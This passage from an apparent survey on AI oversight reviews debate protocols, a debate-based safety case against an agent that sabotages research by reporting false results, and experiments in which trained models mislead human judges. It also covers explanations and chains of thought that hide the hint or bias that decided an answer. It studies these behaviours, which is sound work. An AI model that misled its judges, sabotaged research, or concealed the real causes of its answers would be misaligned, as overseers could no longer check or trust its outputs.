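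The opponent never has to know which answer is wrong. If the limit is 4 and the argument has three levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 300 runs, each with at most one human judgement, would catch it 99% of the time. If every split had 99 subclaims, the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at its lowest level.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and each debater's best policy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. This should make training easier, because the opponent doesn't need a new strategy for every way the first debater might lie.

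Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that participants can get people's answers but can't see how people reach them. If the best available argument has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge and an honest opponent together need about ρ to the power d judgements, including those the opponent predicts for itself. With three levels of ten subclaims that must all be true, they need about 1,000 judgements, which cover the entire argument.

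The limit supports Barnes's view that the newer protocols leave the hardest cases unsolved. It does not rule out an approach she has suggested, finding out when debaters could locate a mistake in an argument if there were one. A mathematician can usually spot a false lemma about primality tests, but can't tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. The proof of the limit does not use such differences in what debaters know. Li and colleagues themselves ask whether a protocol could benefit from the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater.

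### Can debaters learn to be honest?

Most of this theory concerns whether a winning strategy exists and how much computation it requires. Lechner and colleagues argue that it should focus on learning instead, because training may never find that strategy. They construct problems on which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Presumably cooperation helps because the debaters can choose arguments to learn from the verdict rather than to win.

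The result doesn't show that typical problems are like this, but it raises a difficulty for a proposal that relies on competition to keep the debaters honest. It is also relevant to Barnes and Christiano's experts, whose knowledge came mostly from experience. A theory that treats the debaters' advantage as extra computing power may leave out the kind of knowledge that is hardest to defend in a debate.

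### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one based on debate, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. Its four main claims are that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that the company can tolerate occasional errors.

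Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. If an agent can win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find, a high score in training is no evidence of honesty. If the judges respond by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, an honest agent will lose whenever its best argument is long and delicate, and it may learn to give whatever answer is easiest to defend. The second claim therefore holds only if dishonest arguments lose under the protocol and there are enough stable arguments for the agent's honest answers to win.

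Prover-estimator debate offers a partial check on whether training has worked. Under its assumptions, developers can compare the prover's average payoff with what an honest prover would earn. If the payoff were well below that amount, they would know that training had failed, but not whether the prover was lying or had no stable argument for the truth. Nobody yet knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments.

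Solving obfuscation would still leave other gaps in the sketch. For example, if judges consistently rate gloomy claims as improbable, a prover can exploit that bias through its choice of subclaims. Irving agrees that systematic human error of this kind can defeat the method. An exchange can also be unsafe even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves, for one model of debate, that a debater can keep winning while choosing its statements to serve another purpose.

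## Experiments with people who judge AI answers and arguments

The theory of checking treats a person's error rates as unknowns, which only experiments can measure. To count judges' mistakes, researchers use questions whose answers are already known. They then put the judges at a disadvantage by giving them only a few minutes or hiding the text that a question is about. This only roughly imitates the position of someone overseeing a stronger model. Someone who can't check a school arithmetic problem in 45 seconds could usually do it in five minutes, but most people could not check the main estimate in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis however long they had.

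### Correct solutions that people struggled to check

Training can make a model's answers more accurate and its reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

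The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably tell which of the original model's solutions were correct. That model had learned from human-written mathematics. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to be able to check the answers.

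The researchers tried to restore legibility, which is how easily a person can check the reasoning accurately. They set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
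3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the game repeats.

Each new verifier trains on sneaky solutions with the mistakes that fooled the last one. Early sneaky solutions were muddled, but some later ones had an error in only one step. In one problem, two flatmates paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds that up to four gallons. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, giving an answer of $100 each.

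Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax.

The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, because no human judgements had gone into the training. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, while a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but illegible solutions. The researchers suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

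The evidence that the sneaky solutions also became better at fooling people is weak. In the pilot it comes from, ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. The tax may be partly avoidable. The model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, and the researchers suggest that one model could solve the problem while another rewrites the solution for readers. In 2026 Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed a "decoupled" version of the game to reduce the tax.

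### Wrong answers that people approved

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%. Developers who train models on human approval run a similar risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

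Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of RLHF on human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

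For the passages, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests. The table compares human verdicts before and after training.

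| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passages, ratings of similar arguments** | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Passages, Chatbot Arena** | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programs, two easiest tests** | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly improved. With the first reward, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

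The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. In one case, a judge's tests missed the faults in a program that passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of them, but it was clearly laid out and failed the first test a judge tried.

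Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training for the passage task. The code cut the passages off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. When they repeated the training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

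Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of a realistic set-up, and that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

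The criticism seems right about the cause. If neither the model nor the judge that trains it has access to the grounds for an answer, the model can only learn to sound right. So the passage experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and the original human verdicts still show that a model can learn to write arguments that mislead people who can read the passage. The programming result has a milder version of the same problem, since the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

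### Critiques and what they leave out

A judge who misses a flaw may recognise it once somebody points it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques, including of their own answers. On a summarising task, the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

The researchers also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into a critique. They compared three measures.

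- G is the average quality of the model's answers.
- D is the quality of the answer that the model picks from several when it predicts which one has least wrong with it.
- C is the quality of the answer picked because its critique was the least severe, with a person checking that the critiques are valid.

Suppose a model writes ten summaries with an average mark of 5 out of 10. Choosing the best one by the model's own predictions gives a summary marked 8, but choosing by its critiques gives one marked 6. The predictions seem to use information about flaws that is missing from the critiques, so a person who reads only the critiques doesn't learn that information.

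The comparison somewhat favours C, because a person helps with C but not with D. On simple tasks such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words, C beat D, partly because the models' predictions about flaws were imperfect. To make the measures more alike, Saunders and colleagues suggest replacing the person with a model that predicts how helpful people would find each critique. They still concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. Any case where D is ahead is stronger evidence of this than it would be in a fair comparison.

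### Debate against a single adviser

Early tests of debate with human judges were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in limited time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then ran longer debates with more skilled debaters for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

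Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two debaters defended opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The researchers ran both formats with either people or GPT-4 as the debaters and advisers.

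The judges tried to maximise a score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. One who was 98% sure of the wrong answer would score below −5.

| Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human debaters** | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
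| **Human adviser** | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| **AI debaters** | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| **AI adviser** | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges did ten points better with debate between people than with a single human adviser. Debate between people was also the only format in which the average judge scored better than someone who stopped immediately. Judges in the other formats were right at least 74% of the time, but they asked for more rounds and were too often confident when they were wrong.

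Debate gave no advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 debated badly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, often repeated quotations, and seldom answered its opponent's points. As an adviser, it was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer, which left less for an opponent to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% when it defended the right answer. When human advisers defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

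Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to become more useful as models became more skilled. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues trained models to be persuasive and did find that debate between models helped human judges more than a single adviser did. The mistakes in the 2023 study also support this expectation. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake a better debater would make less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a more skilled adviser would hide it better.

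The statistical evidence for this result is not very strong. A gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the sessions were independent, but some shared a story or a participant. The researchers also added the single adviser months after the debates had started, by which time the group of debaters had changed.

A more important limit is that what the judges didn't know was written in the story, so an honest debater who had read it could usually expose a lie by quoting a sentence. Barnes and Christiano's debaters knew that an argument about physics was wrong but could not say where, and no quotation would have helped them. The story study is therefore good evidence that debate brings out facts one side would like to hide, but it hardly tests obfuscated arguments.

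### An adviser who is usually right

When an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees gets only half the questions right, so an oversight method can easily do better. Real AI systems usually try to give the right answer. If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, and an oversight method has to beat that score to be worth using. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used a comparison of this kind, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports no known case in which a method using human judges and a leading model had beaten the score from always agreeing with the model.

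The paper also re-examines an encouraging 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues looked at 399 of the conversations about factual questions. People who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and people who sent none did best.

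A simple strategy could explain this. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 70 right. The model gets 75 right, spread evenly across the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the 40 she knows and copies the model on the other 60, she gets about 85 right without judging any arguments. But if the model gets all of her 40 right and still only 75 in total, the same strategy gets her 75, no better than the model alone.

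The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have asked more about the harder questions. On questions about long stories, where few people could have known the answer, the number of messages made no difference. Still, the pattern fits a review of 106 experiments, cited in *Confirmation bias*, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

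Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

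The main experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, they stated how confident they were in each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their confidence. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and revised it again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

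The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had agreed with every answer. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

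On average, the research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Many took the lack of any contradiction as support for the answer. One person who had accepted a wrong answer about evidence law reported finding "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

A search that finds nothing wrong with an answer should make a person more confident only to the extent that it would have exposed a mistake. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure of the model's answer, and her research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become about 79% sure. When the answer is wrong, she will end up 79% sure of it four times in five and certain that it's wrong the fifth time, so her confidence will average 63%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should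 therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, even if her research is poor. The participants became more confident in them, which suggests that they overestimated how much their research could reveal. Since there were only 12 wrong answers, the websites people found about those questions may also have been unusually misleading.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They don't claim that better methods would fail in the same way. Neither experiment included a multi-round debate, and an expert judge might have noticed mistakes that freelancers without medical or legal training could not.

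### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

None of these experiments directly measures how much a particular justification helps a reader. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the justification. A rater who has seen the justification then judges the same answer. This sorts the answers into four groups.

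| | Verdict without the justification was wrong | Verdict without the justification was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | FP: the rater accepted it | TN: the rater rejected it |
| **Answer is right** | FN: the rater rejected it | TP: the rater accepted it |

For each group, v is the share of verdicts that are right when the rater has the justification. For example, if raters accepted ten wrong answers without the justifications and rejected four of them after reading them, v_FP is 0.4. The overall score is the average of the four:

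v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

A good justification has to correct the verdicts in the FP and FN groups without overturning the correct ones in the TN and TP groups. Equal weights prevent a model from scoring well merely because it is usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer, 90% of the verdicts are right, but v_bal is only 0.5 because the rater never catches a mistake.

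The researchers tested 19 university students on 40 competition mathematics problems with answers from AI models. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with a justification, with up to four minutes for each and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150 in each condition, which is too small to be evidence that justifications do harm. There was also no sign that justifications helped these students, who could often work out the answer themselves.

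For everything else, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters. They let the models reason before judging an answer alone, but not before judging one with a justification, because these settings best matched the students' verdicts. Agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but many researchers would call it moderate.

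Seven models answered questions from five benchmarks. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Right answers | v_bal | v_FP | v_TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.963 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.982 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.991 |
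| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.967 |

The more accurate models generally have lower scores, and nearly all the difference comes from wrong answers. When raters had accepted a wrong answer shown without its justification, reading the justification led them to reject the answer about 60% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 7% of the time for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on the competition problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of all, 0.833, while Qwen3 was right 98% of the time and scored 0.516. An accurate model can write justifications that expose its mistakes, but its accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will.

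The table doesn't show that accurate models write more deceptive justifications. A model that is right 98% of the time probably gets only a handful of the 200 questions in each benchmark wrong, and these are likely to be the hardest ones. The raters may have missed those mistakes because the problems were too hard for them, regardless of the justification. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two explanations would take a more controlled comparison, such as one with identical justifications across models. Either way, when a very accurate model gives one of its rare wrong answers, users can seldom tell from the justification that it is wrong.

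They also followed two models through training, and concluded that accuracy rose while verifiability changed little. Their detailed figures are a little more favourable, since v_bal rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 from the start of training to the end in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. But v_TN fell in all eight, for example from 0.90 to 0.83 for Tulu on GSM8K. This means that raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer on its own were more likely to change their minds after reading a justification from the fully trained model than one from the start of training.

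The researchers then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal language and shorter text lowered the scores on GSM8K and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Expressing doubt where a model's confidence was lowest worked no better than expressing doubt everywhere, because the models' confidence often did not match whether their answers were correct.

The use of AI raters matters most here, because they could easily miss the benefit of a clearer layout. A person with three minutes to read a long block of text has a difficulty that a language model may not have. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Runtao Zhou and colleagues, which found that more readable formats did help people find errors. However, they also cite a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, which found that explanations can make people more confident in wrong answers even when the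 explanations add no information.

Two methods of rewriting did raise the scores, and both added information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not work reliably for factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten text included notes beside claims the model found false or could not confirm. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. But the rater then relies on the stronger model's check as well as on the justification, and somebody still has to decide whether to trust that model.

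## Explanations that are not how the model reached its answer

An explanation can be correct and easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer. When asked to add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. If asked how it got that, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Every step is right and easy to confirm. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method, which researchers found by tracing the model's internal calculation. One process estimated the total at around 92, while a parallel process worked out the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together these gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

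Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The explanation can therefore differ from the method without any attempt to mislead. Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them in a way that resembles turning a clock hand. Anthropic's tracing captures only a fraction of a model's calculation, so it can't completely rule out that its model also did some carrying.

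### Having good reasons and believing for those reasons

Epistemologists have long studied the same gap in people. The basing relation links a belief to the reasons for which a person actually holds it, which may not be the best reasons she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts an example by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that he committed the first seven, and everyone believes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that does show this. The lawyer can see that the argument works, but he wants so badly for the killer of all eight to have been found that it would never have convinced him by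 itself, and he still believes the conclusion only because of the cards.

Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know from the argument that his client was innocent. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer believes in his client's innocence only because of the cards. A juror doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she can check the argument herself, but someone thinking of hiring the lawyer for another case would want to know about the cards.

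Most accounts of the basing relation require the reason to cause the belief, but not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, drops his tea in surprise and scalds his leg. Seeing her helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for the belief.

Leite uses the basing relation to connect being justified with the activity of justifying. A person may have good evidence for a belief and hold it out of wishful thinking, so to be justified she must hold it for good reasons. When she sincerely states her reasons, she ordinarily commits herself to them and so makes them her reasons, much as sincerely declaring an intention settles what she intends. If she could never produce a certain reason, even when rested and thinking clearly, Leite sees no sense in which she holds the belief for that reason. So a person whose belief is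 justified by good reasons must be able to offer them. (Not everyone accepts the starting point. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the idea that a justified belief must be based on good reasons.)

Leite makes an exception for rationalisers, who sincerely give reasons that do not explain why they believe what they do. For Leite, stating a reason makes it a person's own only if it also helps to explain what they believe and do. It is unclear whether a language model can make the kind of commitments Leite has in mind. But if Anthropic's tracing is right, Claude's explanation fails Leite's condition anyway, because carrying the 1 does not explain why Claude answered 95.

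### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a matching distinction for AI systems. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the system's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the program's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge relies on it in a decision with legal consequences.

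Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An experiment on how well people judge answers with and without justifications therefore doesn't measure faithfulness.

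Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect anyone to ever find a perfectly faithful one. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Researchers still don't agree on how to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the existing measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

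### Experiments with planted hints

The most common test plants a hint and checks whether the model mentions it.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Researchers ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the professor.

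Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they biased some prompts through the worked examples, for instance by making the position of the right answer follow a pattern, and others by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned these biases.

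In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information the model should not have had. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Rewarding models for correct answers raised these rates only modestly, and the gains soon levelled off.

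Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's training mattered more than its size. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap between the highest and lowest models is much larger.

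*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also compared the chain of thought with the final answer a user reads. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 models, the hint appeared as follows.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Only in the chain of thought** | 55.4% |
| **In both** | 32.3% |
| **Only in the final answer** | 0.5% |
| **In neither** | 11.8% |

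Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time.

The rate also depends on the kind of hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Whether a chain of thought is faithful also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. For *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers predicted models' final answers from their internal states while the models were still writing. On ordinary exam questions, they could do this early, well before the text revealed the answer. On harder science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually.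 *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model already confident of its answer gains little by deriving it again. Similarly, Claude presumably didn't need to carry the 1 to add 36 and 59.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. Replacing the failed ones with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had influenced those answers even though it left out the hint.

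They also had the models answer each question many times. With the hint about the professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had a chance below 50%. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from having to compress a complicated process into a short text. But a user normally reads only one attempt, and a model that mentioned the hint just 13% of the time would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. For hints hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference.

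Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is different from a false statement, but an explanation can be entirely true and still leave out the factor that decided the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the chain of thought gives no false cause, but a reader could not have predicted from it what the model did. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants the explanation for.

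### Finding out whether the answer is true

A person who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95 can rely on the school method, however the model computed the answer. Lean's kernel likewise accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any record of how Claude and Alpöge found it. An unfaithful explanation is also not a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and correctness.

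This works best when the argument settles the question. Many practical arguments only weigh considerations, and a model may be able to make a reasonable case for either side. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4 deciding on two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying good creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. A loan officer who saw either explanation alone might well have found it reasonable. But if the model would have argued equally well for the opposite decision, its argument is little evidence that the decision was right.

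### Predicting what the model will do next

The actual cause matters more when someone wants to predict how the model will behave in other cases. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed Claude's explanation would expect it to add 20-digit numbers the same way. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough for 36 + 59, but they would not determine most digits of a 20-digit sum. Claude could do better by writing out the columns one at a time, because its answer would then depend on the written steps.

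A recommendation can mislead in the same way. Suppose the haulage firm asks a model which of two garages should service its lorries, and the model recommends the first because, it says correctly, that garage is cheaper. If the model actually chose it because it came first on the list, the firm loses nothing this time. But if the planner concludes that the model selects for low prices and lets it choose unsupervised next year, it may pick the more expensive garage if that one is listed first.

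Arcuschin and colleagues looked for hidden factors of this kind in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. They changed one detail at a time and counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. An effect this small would make few predictions about individual applicants wrong, but a lender would still need to know about it, and reading the explanations would rarely reveal it.

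Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured directly whether explanations help with prediction. An observer, itself an AI model, sees another model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. It then predicts that model's answer about a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

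(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises observers' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%, because it removes a quarter of their errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations can contain information about its own criteria that an outsider could not work out from the answer. But most of the observers' errors remained, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

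GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation when asked about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that principle. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases.

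Larger models may explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would alter their answer, then made the change. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the answer did change. Mayne and colleagues found a similar improvement in one family of models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones, so size alone probably won't solve the problem.

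### People rationalise too

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues that demonstrates this. Participants chose which of two photographed faces was more attractive. The experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

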